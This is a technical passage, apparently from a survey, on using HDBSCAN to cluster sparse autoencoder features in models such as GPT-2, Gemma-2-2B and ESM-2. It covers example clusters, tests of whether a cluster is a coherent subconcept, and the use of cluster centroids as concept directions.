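The cooking cluster is the best case for labelling groups of features instead of single ones. Six of the eleven individual explanations are about food, such as adding olive oil or baking something for a certain time. GPT-4o mini explained two of the other five features as punctuation or special characters, one as numerical values, one as spatial relationships and one as adjustments to "a particular setting or space". In the joint explanation, the whole family activates on cooking processes and ingredients.

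The mistakes plausibly arise because recipes are full of quantities, punctuation and phrases like "in a bowl", so a labeller given only one feature's passages may describe the token and miss the recipe setting. The setting is easier to identify when the labeller is given the feature alongside ten others, because they all share it.

However, the joint explanation might have been the same even if the individual labels were right. Six of the eleven features are plainly about food, so a language model would probably answer "cooking" even if the other five fired on punctuation and numbers in every kind of text. The clustering is some evidence against this, because HDBSCAN grouped all eleven using only their decoder directions. Measuring how much of each feature's activation occurs in recipes would test this directly. If a punctuation feature fires mainly in recipes, its original label was misleading,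 but if it fires on punctuation everywhere, the cluster's label is wrong for that feature.

Grouping features by their written explanations would probably have broken this cluster up, since the mislabelled features would be grouped with real punctuation and number features. But this method can also create groups from labelling errors. Marcílio-Jr and Eler, who used it on SmolLM2 features, marked the activating token in each passage with double angle brackets before asking a language model for an explanation. Several of the explanations treat these brackets as part of the text. One of the subclusters they describe contains placeholder markers, with double angle brackets as the example, so the prompt probably created part of that group. They used GPT-5 mini, a newer model than Lim and colleagues had, so using a newer labelling model doesn't automatically prevent these errors.

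### How much the chosen examples show

Lim and colleagues chose their clusters by hand and don't report how many others lacked a theme. The compass cluster is number 888 in layer 0, the cooking cluster is number 435 in layer 8, and layer 5 has at least 1,297 clusters. If numbering starts at zero and each number comes from a single run, the three layers have at least 2,622 clusters in total. The post describes five of them, including the one for "points", so the share with a clear theme could be anywhere from a fraction of a percent to nearly all. The published examples therefore can't show whether the clusters "tend to be highly interpretable", as the post claims.

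*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder* presents no clusters from Gemma-2-2B, although the team ran HDBSCAN on that model too. In a reply to a comment, the team said that k-means and agglomerative clustering gave mixed results, but gave no details. It is therefore unclear whether finding the clusters they do present required HDBSCAN.

The cluster of 17 compass features is too specific to have arisen by chance. Even if 100 of the layer's 24,576 features responded to compass words, which is a generous estimate, the probability that 17 features drawn at random would all be among them is below one in 10⁴⁰. Browsing a few thousand random groups would almost certainly not produce such a cluster. Decoder directions alone therefore contain enough information to recover some families of features.

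Selection is a bigger concern for loose topics. Someone who looks for any shared theme within each of 2,600 groups will find some that seem to fit together, especially if a language model proposes the theme. Drawing clusters at random would avoid this. For example, if 45 of 50 clusters drawn this way had a clear theme, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all clusters with one would be about 79% to 96%.

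*Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* used k-means to divide activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split these to reach 2,048. A language model judge could distinguish a real cluster from a decoy about 97% of the time. This success rate can't be carried over to SAE features because it was measured on raw activations. Lim and colleagues report no comparable figure.

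Lim and colleagues also made one observation that doesn't depend on a few chosen clusters. They used UMAP to make a two-dimensional map of the clustered features in each layer and found that neighbouring layers often looked alike. In GPT-2, layers 1 to 3 resembled one another, as did layers 4 to 6. In Gemma-2-2B, the same was true of layers 4 and 5, layers 11 to 14, and layers 19 to 22. The SAEs for different layers were trained separately, so the resemblance suggests that the groups reflect something in the model. But Lim and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, and some is to be expected because each layer adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring SAEs train on similar data.

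### Years but not weekdays

Leask and colleagues' 2024 study of calendar features in GPT-2 was a stricter test in one respect, because they already knew which features the clustering should find. They had selected weekday features by checking that the most active token was the same day in all 20 passages that activated the feature most strongly. They looked for single-year features in the same way.

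UMAP mapped the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features to two dimensions. Most of the single-year features lay close together on the map, and HDBSCAN found a cluster that corresponded to them.

They compared this cluster with the hand-picked set by plotting the features of each along its first two principal components, the two perpendicular directions along which a group's members vary most. The two plots looked very similar. They didn't report how many of the year features the cluster contained, or how many other features it included. These components describe only the main spread of a group, so a cluster could miss a fifth of the years and still produce nearly the same plot.

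The components contained a timeline. The features for ranges of years that Leask and colleagues hand-picked appeared in calendar order. Features that weren't directly about years also fell roughly into historical order. A feature for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, and one for Donald Trump came after them. The order wasn't perfect, since "medieval" landed near "fascism". The researchers also labelled only features that a person could date. But if clustering can recover these components, it could reveal a timeline that nobody had thought to look for.

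Leask and colleagues couldn't interpret the principal components of the vast majority of the other clusters, and no cluster corresponded to weekdays or months. They suggested that many features may have no interpretable linear relationship to one another, or that their clustering method was poor, and said they had spent little time refining it. A cluster can also be coherent without having interpretable components. The cooking features share a topic, for example, but may have no natural order. These failures are compatible with Lim and colleagues' more optimistic impression, because the two teams were looking for different things.

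Lim and colleagues did find a weekday cluster in the same language model, and several differences could explain why:

- **The two-dimensional map.** Weekdays are a small family, with only ten features even in Leask and colleagues' largest SAE. At UMAP's common setting of 15 neighbours, each feature in a family of ten would have at least six neighbours outside it, and those could pull the family apart. The year family is probably larger, since it also includes features for ranges of years. Lim and colleagues apparently clustered without this step.
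- **The minimum cluster size.** Leask and colleagues' setting is unknown, and a minimum above ten would have ruled out a separate weekday cluster.
- **The number of attempts.** Lim and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on an SAE for every layer and describe a weekday cluster in one of them. Leask and colleagues describe the result for a single SAE.
- **The standard for success.** Leask and colleagues wanted a cluster that matched a known set, so one that mixed weekdays with months would have counted as a failure. Lim and colleagues accepted a cluster that includes "yesterday", and they don't say whether it has all the weekday features in its layer.

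The UMAP map is the most likely explanation. Running HDBSCAN on the 49,152-feature SAE with and without UMAP, at the same settings, would test this.

### Protein features

Simon and Zou studied ESM-2, a model whose tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They could compare its features with annotations from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database that records what many stretches of amino acids do. These labels don't depend on a language model. They discuss three clusters and show three features from each.

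One cluster contains three features related to the binding sites of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. One feature activates just before the catalytic loop, the part of the site that carries out the reaction, and the other two activate on different regions near the loop. But on the proteins that most strongly activated any one of the features, the other two also exceeded 80% of their maximum activation. These features resemble those in the Monday and Tuesday example, so clustering by amino-acid-level co-activation could easily have separated them.

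The second cluster contains one narrow feature and two broader ones. All three match the annotation for TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to take in nutrients. These receptors have a beta barrel, a sheet of protein rolled into a tube. The narrow feature detects them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.998. The broader two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they also activate on other beta barrels. They still activate on the receptors, so this isn't absorption. Averaging the three features would mix a specific concept with a general one.

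The features in the third cluster had no Swiss-Prot label, but Simon and Zou identified them as detectors for glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features in ESM-2's SAEs. Clusters can be especially useful for interpreting the rest, because if one member of a cluster has a known function, researchers have a reason to test the others for it.

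The F1 scores make the description of the receptor cluster more precise than those of the GPT-2 examples. But Simon and Zou also picked their clusters by hand, and they don't say how many others made biological sense. They ran a control for individual features by training SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Those SAEs had hundreds of features for single amino acids but none for the more complex Swiss-Prot concepts. Simon and Zou report no equivalent control for the clusters.

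### Other runs

Few published studies from 2025 and 2026 ran HDBSCAN on SAE features. *Beyond Black Boxes* did, but it clustered activation patterns, so its clusters aren't evidence about decoder directions.

Bricken and colleagues first used this method in 2023, in the paper that described feature splitting. They pooled the 4,608 features of their two smaller dictionaries, reduced them to ten dimensions with UMAP, and ran HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 3. They used the clusters to organize a list of features for readers to browse and didn't evaluate the clusters separately. Because the features came from two dictionaries, a cluster of three could consist of one broad feature from one dictionary and the two features that replaced it in the other.

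For vision models, the closest evidence comes from plots of features that weren't clustered with HDBSCAN. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) examined an early layer of Inception-v1, where researchers had already proposed families of features such as curve detectors. A UMAP plot of an ordinary SAE showed meaningful structure within families but fuzzy boundaries between them, and HDBSCAN would probably struggle with such data. The families separated much more clearly with a group crosscoder, a related kind of dictionary designed to capture symmetries such as rotation. But that plot also used a different measure of distance, so the improvement may have come from the dictionary, the distance or both.

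## Testing whether a cluster is a coherent subconcept

Researchers picked the published example clusters by hand, so most of the groups that HDBSCAN returns remain untested. Calling a group a coherent subconcept implies that people or language models can name what its members share, that the same grouping recurs when someone repeats the work, and that the members have similar effects inside the model. Each claim needs its own test, because a group can meet one and fail the others. For example, a group of features for four spellings of "north" is easy to name, but the model might use the feature for the capitalized form to predict "Carolina" and the one for the lowercase form to predict "of".

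### The intruder test

In an intruder test, a judge sees several items from one group and one from outside it, and tries to pick out the outsider. *SPINE* (2017) used this test on word embeddings, with human raters who tried to find one random word mixed in with four related ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapts it to single SAE features, with a language model as the judge. The model sees four passages that activate the feature and one that activates only other features. The test doesn't require a written explanation of the feature, so a bad explanation can't affect the result.

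To test a cluster, give the judge passages from four of its members and from one feature outside it. A judge who guesses is right one time in five. Over ten trials, the probability of 6 or more correct answers by luck is

$$P(X \ge 6) = \sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.2^{\,j}\,0.8^{\,10-j} = 0.0064$$

That is convincing for one cluster chosen in advance. But a layer can have 1,000 clusters, and if all of them were meaningless, about six would pass by chance.

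Requiring 7 correct answers out of 10 lowers the expected number of false passes to 0.9, but it also rejects more real clusters. If the judge is right 60% of the time on a loose but real cluster, that cluster passes only 38% of the time. Running more trials reduces these rejections. With 30 trials, getting 14 correct answers by luck is about as unlikely as getting 7 out of 10, but the same loose cluster reaches 14 about 95% of the time.

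*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies features of a protein model, uses a similarly strict threshold. It runs 24 to 54 trials per feature and requires the judge's accuracy to be at least 0.5, which guessing would achieve for at most one in 1,000 features. Of its 141 features, 61 would pass a looser test of significance at the 5% level. If all 141 were meaningless, about seven would pass that test by chance.

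These probabilities assume independent trials, but trials on a small cluster aren't independent. A cluster of five features has only five different sets of four, so ten trials have to reuse the same members with new passages and new intruders. A cluster of three has to be shown in full with one intruder, so a guess is right one time in four, and the probability of guessing at least 7 out of 10 correctly is 0.35%.

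An intruder from the nearest other cluster, or from the noise features just outside the cluster, is a harder test of where the cluster ends than an unrelated one. A judge can separate a legal citation from four recipes without noticing anything specific about the recipes. The intruder should also fire about as often as the cluster's members, since otherwise the judge might recognize it by how unusual its passages are.

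### Predicting activations from a label

A cluster can pass the intruder test even when its label is wrong. The label can be tested by having a language model write it from some of the passages, then having a judge use only the label to predict which held-out passages activate the cluster's features.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind on clusters of documents. A language model assigns each text to a cluster using only the clusters' written descriptions, and a cluster's score is the share of its texts that the model assigns back to it. In one grouping of solutions to math problems, a cluster about counting objects scored 0.98, while one about time, distance and speed scored 0.42. Both descriptions sound reasonable, so reading them would not have revealed the problem with the second cluster.

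Holding out a whole SAE feature is a stricter test than holding out a few passages. The labeller sees every feature in the cluster except one, and the judge uses the label to pick the missing feature's passages out of a mixture. In the cooking cluster, this would test whether a label based on the six obvious food features also predicts where the punctuation and number features fire.

The judge should see equal numbers of positive and negative passages. Zhang and Wang point out that random text may contain no positive example of a rare feature. If a feature fires on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of missing it, and a judge could then score perfectly by always answering "no". Some negatives should come from neighbouring clusters, because otherwise a label as broad as "food" may score as well as "baking instructions".

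### The decoy test

The study that clustered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct activations with k-means used a decoy test. In each of 500 trials, a language model judge saw two sets of 20 passages. One set came from a single cluster, and the decoy set had one passage from each of 20 other clusters. Guessing would be right half the time. The judge was right 97% of the time with clusters and about 79% of the time with SAE features.

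The study never formed clusters of SAE features, so the gap is not evidence about them. The comparison was also uneven. The test used the 20 highest-ranked passages for each cluster and each SAE feature. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate passages, while an average SAE feature had only about 39, so its top 20 included many weak activations.

The score was also close to perfect with only 64 clusters and hardly rose with 2,048. Broad topics pass this test so easily that it can't identify a subconcept. Replacing the mixed decoy set with 20 passages from one neighbouring cluster would make the test harder, provided the judge also gets a label or a few examples showing which set is correct.

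### Repeating the clustering

The simplest test of recurrence is to cluster the same features again after a small change, such as dropping a tenth of them. The adjusted Rand index compares two such runs by counting pairs of features. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first and second run, $P_{12}$ the number that do so in both, and $N$ the number of all pairs:

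$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{P_{12} - P_1P_2/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_1+P_2) - P_1P_2/N}$$

The term $P_1P_2/N$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the first run groups six features as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the second groups them as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Then $P_1$ is 6, $P_2$ is 7, $P_{12}$ is 4 and $N$ is 15. The index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, although only feature 3 changed clusters.

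HDBSCAN's noise label can make this index badly misleading. For example, two runs on 1,000 features might leave the same 900 as noise and each sort the other 100 at random into 20 clusters of five. If noise is treated as one cluster, the index is above 0.99, even though the runs share almost no real clusters. Treating each noise feature as its own cluster lowers the index to about 0.04.

A single index for the whole dictionary doesn't show which clusters are stable. Each cluster can be scored separately by computing its Jaccard overlap with its best match in each repeated run and averaging over the runs. This score penalizes small clusters when the runs drop features at random. If each run drops a tenth of all features, a three-feature cluster loses at least one member 27% of the time, and the remaining features are too few to form a cluster if the minimum size is 3. Dropping only features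 outside the cluster being tested avoids this.

### Retraining the SAE

A cluster that survives resampling may still be an artifact of one SAE, because training with a different random seed can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this effect in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched features between SAEs that differed only in their seed, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing between two sets. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features met this standard in Pythia-160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B.

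Even with SAEs trained from nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its match in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A good label is therefore weak evidence that a feature will recur.

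Results varied widely in later studies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three seeds for a small Pythia model. Both teams required a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 but didn't check the encoder, so their standard is looser than Paulo and Belrose's.

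| Work | SAE | Share of features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | 42% between two seeds |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 30% between two seeds |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, TopK with K = 64 | 52% in at least 95% of runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 76% to 81% in at least 95% of runs |
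| Lim, Dasari and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 features, TopK with K = 64 | 64% in all three seeds |
| Lim, Dasari and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 features, TopK with K = 128 | 56% in all three seeds |
| Lim, Dasari and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 features, TopK with K = 256 | 3% in all three seeds |

Dead features only partly explain the last row, since only about 16% of the features that fired recurred. All three teams gave every SAE the same data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match, so recurrence could be lower with a different data order.

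If each member of a five-feature cluster had an independent 42% chance of recurring, all five would recur only about 1% of the time. But features in a cluster probably recur more often than average. Lim, Dasari and colleagues measured how crowded each feature's surroundings are by averaging its cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours. When they compared a stable feature with an unstable one, the stable feature had the higher average 82% of the time, while it fired more often only 61% of the time. They had expected the opposite relationship between crowding and stability, because a crowded region seems to leave an SAE more freedom to place its features differently.

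A feature in a crowded region could also match by accident, because another SAE is likely to have a feature nearby. One check is whether matched features fire together. The median correlation between partners was 0.90, while the correlation for the second-best match was close to zero. Since HDBSCAN forms clusters from crowded regions, its clusters probably contain more reproducible features than the points it labels as noise. Nobody appears to have tested this on HDBSCAN clusters.

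### Groups that survive without their members

A cluster can recur in a second SAE even when none of its individual features do. Suppose a cluster has 16 features, and each decoder direction is an equal mixture of one shared direction and one private direction, with all the private directions perpendicular to the shared one and to each other. Any two members then have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose a second SAE learns the same shared direction but spans the space of private directions with a different perpendicular set of 16, each spread evenly over the original ones. The best match between individual features has a cosine of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so every feature fails the 0.7 test, but the centroids of the two clusters have a cosine of at least 0.88.

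Gerasimov and colleagues ran a related test on synthetic data in 32 dimensions. They gave each of 80 features its own direction and confined another 20 to a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently on each run.

The recurring subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 are less specific evidence. Their analysis pooled all the unstable features, roughly 1,600 per SAE, which effectively span about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions. That is far too broad to be a subconcept, so the result makes it plausible that small groups survive but doesn't demonstrate it.

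One way to test a cluster is to run HDBSCAN with the same settings on SAEs trained with two different seeds and pair the clusters by their centroids. The next step is to check whether the paired clusters fire on the same text, for example by correlating each cluster's total activation across documents. Averaging makes centroids easier to match than individual features, so random groups of features of the same size need to go through the same procedure as a baseline.

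Comparing SAEs from different layers cannot replace retraining. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. The similar maps of clustered features in neighbouring Gemma-2-2B layers may therefore partly reflect that shared seed.

### Ablating members singly and together

To test whether members act alike, researchers ablate them, or switch them off. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies this to a whole set of features $S$ at once. With $F$ again for the rest of the model, the change in the output is

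$$\Delta_S(\mathbf{x}) = F\Big(\mathbf{x} - \sum_{i\in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big) - F(\mathbf{x})$$

The test can start with each feature separately, averaging its effect over the tokens where it fires, and then take the cosine between the averages. This works better here than causal similarity, which is zero for features that never fire together and so would reject a cluster of weekday features.

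Even a single feature may not have a consistent effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated individual features of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and found that the changes in the output rarely shared one direction (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*). Features linked to facts, such as a city's country, tended to have effects along several directions. Features involved in copying or in following a rule from the prompt had mostly diffuse effects. Splitting a feature's contexts in half and comparing its average effect in each half shows how much agreement to expect. If those two averages have a cosine of only 0.6, two different features with a cosine of 0.55 are about as similar as this test can show.

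Ablating one feature at a time can also produce effects too small to compare. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features of an image classifier individually. The score of the correct class fell by only 0.098 on average and no prediction changed, possibly because other features carry the same information.

Ablating a whole cluster at once can reveal whether its features back one another up. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing two units of a small digit classifier together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For one digit, the network misclassified more than half of the images only when both units were missing. A cluster's features probably back one another up if their joint effect is well above the sum of their single effects. If the two are about equal, the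 features may contribute separately.

When features fire on different tokens, the joint effect of removing them has to be measured over whole passages. At a token where only the Monday feature fires, removing both the Monday and Tuesday features is the same as removing Monday alone. But later tokens can draw on both words through attention, which moves information between positions, so if one feature can compensate for the loss of the other, the effect would appear there.

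A large effect from ablating a cluster's features together doesn't establish that they share a concept. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ablated a geometric cluster of 455 GPT-2 features, which raised the model's loss by 2.39 nats per prediction. Removing only their contribution along the main axis of variation in the activations still raised it by 0.83 nats. Any group that pushes along such an axis will have a large effect, whatever its topic. Damage concentrated in relevant text is a better sign of a shared concept. For example, ablating a cooking cluster should hurt predictions in recipes much more than in news reports.

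Ablation can also test whether a cluster recurs across seeds. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablated single features of image models and then their matches in another SAE. In the notation above, the output error between two sets $S$ and $T$ is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} \lVert \Delta_T(\mathbf{x}) - \Delta_S(\mathbf{x}) \rVert^2}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} \lVert \Delta_S(\mathbf{x}) \rVert^2}$$

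Li counts a pair as equivalent if the error is at most 0.25, which is the error for an effect in the right direction but half as large. Between 12% and 70% of matched features met this standard, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. None did when Li shuffled the matches. The same formula would test whether a cluster from one SAE ($S$) and its counterpart from another ($T$) have the same effect, even if their members differ.

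### Control groups

Every score should be compared with scores for groups that HDBSCAN did not form, most simply random groups of the same size. For ablation, the random features should also be about as active as those in the cluster, because removing more active features does more damage whatever they represent. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable features, they removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their firing less often. If a cluster scores higher than all of 99 matched random groups, the p-value is 0.01. Screening a thousand clusters requires a stricter threshold, and therefore far more random groups.

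Random groups are easy to beat if a cluster's features all fire on the same word. The "side" cluster would pass most intruder tests for that reason alone. A stricter control matches the cluster for word overlap. For each feature $i$, let $p_i(v)$ be the share of its activations that fall on word $v$, ignoring capitals and leading spaces. The overlap between two features is

$$O(i,j) = \sum_v \min\{p_i(v),\,p_j(v)\}$$

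Word overlap between features is 1 if they fire on the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. The control group consists of features outside the cluster with about the same average overlap. If the judge finds intruders equally well in both groups, word overlap is enough to explain the cluster's score. Replacing the activating word with a blank is an easier check, though the judge may still infer the word from the rest of the passage.

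### Random networks

Another control is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model explained each sampled feature, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were often similar.

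A random network can produce such features because it still processes real text. Each word has the same embedding every time it appears, and random layers preserve much of that information. When Heap and colleagues instead gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores fell to about chance.

In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Recurrence across seeds distinguished trained models from random ones more clearly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that few features recurred between SAEs trained on a random GPT-2, although explanations of the features could still score well.

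Heap and colleagues randomized some models completely and kept the trained embeddings in others. Both kinds of model would be useful for testing clusters. The compass cluster comes from the start of GPT-2, so a network with trained embeddings and random layers would probably reproduce it. If the embeddings were random too, nothing would place "north" and "North" close together, and the cluster should disappear. A cluster from a later layer, such as cooking, would be better evidence of learned structure if neither kind of randomized model produced a comparable one.

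### Cluster validity indices

Validity indices score a clustering from distances alone. The best known is the silhouette. For a point $x$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

$$s(x) = \frac{b-a}{\max\{a,b\}}$$

The silhouette averages distances over all members of a cluster, so it favours compact, round clusters, but HDBSCAN can also produce chain-shaped ones. For example, suppose one cluster is a chain of ten vectors spaced 10 degrees apart, from 0 to 90, and another is a tight group at 130, 132 and 134 degrees. The vector at 90 is only 10 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the chain and 40 from the other group. But its average distance is 50 degrees to the rest of the chain and 42 to the other group, so its silhouette is −0.16, as if it were in the wrong cluster.

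The silhouette can also be low for a well-separated SAE family, because even unrelated decoder directions are not very far apart. If the members of a family have cosines of 0.5 with one another and are perpendicular to everything else, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 1.41, so the silhouette is only 0.29.

The density-based validity index, usually called DBCV, is better suited to HDBSCAN. It connects the points of each cluster with a minimum spanning tree based on a version of mutual reachability distance. The sparseness of a cluster is the longest edge inside its tree, leaving out the edges to the outermost points. Its separation is the shortest such distance to another cluster, again ignoring the outermost points. The validity of a cluster is

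$$V(C) = \frac{\mathrm{separation}(C) - \mathrm{sparseness}(C)}{\max\{\mathrm{separation}(C),\ \mathrm{sparseness}(C)\}}$$

This score ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the gap around a cluster is wider than the widest gap within it, so the chain scores well above zero. DBCV multiplies each cluster's score by the cluster's size, adds the results, and divides by the total number of points, including noise. With 90% noise, the overall index cannot exceed 0.1, so the scores of individual clusters are more informative.

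The index is awkward to use on decoder directions because its core distance raises the reciprocal of each distance to the power of the number of dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, this overflows double-precision arithmetic for any two features with a cosine similarity above about 0.73, unless the program works with logarithms. The index is also unreliable for clusters of three, whose trees have only two edges, both ending at an outermost point.

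DBCV scores clusters by the same gaps in density that HDBSCAN uses to find them, so a high score is not independent evidence that a cluster means anything. It can help choose between settings or identify clusters that are barely separated. Jiang and colleagues preferred to score their document clusters with language model judgments, arguing that geometric measures may not reflect how useful a grouping is to someone exploring the data.

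## Using the cluster centroid as a concept direction

A cluster that passes these tests is a list of features, but many uses require a single vector. The obvious choice is the centroid, the average of the members' decoder directions. Unrelated vectors also have an average, so the centroid needs separate checks.

### Three ways to average

Write $\mathbf{d}_i$ for the unit-length decoder directions of the cluster's n members. Each version of the centroid is a weighted mean $\mathbf{m}$, rescaled to length one:

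$$\mathbf{m} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \mathbf{c} = \frac{\mathbf{m}}{\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert}$$

| Centroid | Weight of feature i |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | $w_i = 1$ |
| Weighted by activation energy | $w_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i^2]$ |
| Weighted by membership probability | $w_i = p_i$, HDBSCAN's membership strength |

The plain mean counts every feature equally, so it depends on how finely the SAE split each part of the concept. The compass cluster in GPT-2 has five features for "west" and three for "east", so its plain mean is probably closer to "west" than to "east".

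Energy weights emphasize the features that contribute most to the model's activations. Each decoder direction has length one, so $f_i^2$ is the squared length of what the feature adds on a token. But one very active feature can dominate the centroid. If one feature in a cluster of five has an energy of 100 and the others have 1 each, it gets 96% of the weight, and the centroid is almost the same as that feature's own direction.

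Membership weights reduce the influence of features at a cluster's edge. In the ten-vector example, group A lies at 0, 2 and 4 degrees, and an extra vector at −6 degrees joins it with a strength of 0.5. The plain mean of the four vectors is at 0 degrees, and the weighted mean is at 0.9 degrees. The weights have no effect in a cluster of exactly the minimum size, because it ends as soon as one member leaves and all its members therefore have a strength of 1.

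*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses membership weights, though not on SAE features. It splits a neuron that responds to several concepts into subunits that each respond to one. For each of the inputs that activate the neuron most, it multiplies the activation of each unit in the previous layer by its connection weight to get that unit's contribution. HDBSCAN clusters these contribution vectors. The membership-weighted mean of each cluster then determines how to divide the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits, which always add up to the original neuron.

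On the image model DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues also tried k-means instead of HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN scored higher on the similarity among each subunit's most activating images (64.9 compared with 52.7), but slightly lower on how well a single concept label predicts a subunit's activation across all images (34.1 compared with 35.6). These comparisons change the clustering algorithm but not the weighting, so they don't show whether a membership-weighted mean is better than a plain one. The clusters are also very different from SAE families, because each contains examples for one neuron, with a default minimum of 1,000.

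### How close the members are to their centroid

The length of the plain mean, before rescaling, depends only on the number of members and their average pairwise cosine r:

$$\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j = \frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}$$

The n products of a vector with itself each equal 1, and the other n(n − 1) products average r. If all pairwise cosines are equal, every member has the same dot product with $\mathbf{m}$, namely $\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2$. Dividing by the length of $\mathbf{m}$ gives each member's cosine with the centroid:

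$$\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{c} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}}$$

If the pairwise cosines differ, the same formula gives the average over the members.

For ten features with pairwise cosines of 0.5, the cosine between each feature and the average is 0.74. For ten unrelated features, it is still 0.32, because each feature makes up a tenth of the average. The baseline for $n$ features is therefore $1/\sqrt{n}$, and only the excess over it is evidence that the members have something in common.

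| Members | r = 0 (baseline) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Three unrelated features have about the same average cosine with their centroid as twenty features with pairwise cosines of 0.3, so a fixed cutoff would favour small clusters. Comparing each feature with the centroid of the others removes the part of this average that comes from the feature's contribution to its own centroid. The average is then 0.67 for ten features with pairwise cosines of 0.5 and 0 for unrelated features.

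A centroid can represent a shared concept better than any member does. If each member mixes a shared direction $\mathbf{s}$ with a perpendicular private one, as in the 16-feature example, it has a cosine of $\sqrt{r}$ with $\mathbf{s}$, while the centroid has

$$\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{s} = \sqrt{\frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}}$$

If ten members have pairwise cosines of 0.5, the centroid has a cosine of 0.95 with the direction they share, while each member has a cosine of 0.71 with it, because averaging shrinks the components unique to each member. This is the main reason to prefer a centroid to a single feature. But averaging also keeps unwanted content that the members share. For example, if a cluster of cooking features also shares the tone of written instructions, the centroid will include that tone.

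An average can also hide smaller groups. In computer vision, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) argue in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* that a single concept vector for "car", trained on labelled images, can average out subconcepts such as nearby and distant cars. They argue that this already happens to smaller subconcepts with only 50 to 100 training images. They fitted one vector per image and studied how the vectors were distributed. For an SAE cluster, a similar precaution is to check every member's cosine similarity with the centroid. If half the members are at 0.9 and half at 0.4, the cluster may contain two families, and the centroid mostly represents one of them.

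### Standing in for a broader feature

The most ambitious claim for a centroid is that it recovers a broad feature that the SAE has split. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* describes clustering as "reverse feature splitting". A cluster in a large SAE might serve as a proxy for a single feature of a smaller one, without training the smaller SAE. The post leaves open whether the two are equivalent and mentions absorption as a complication.

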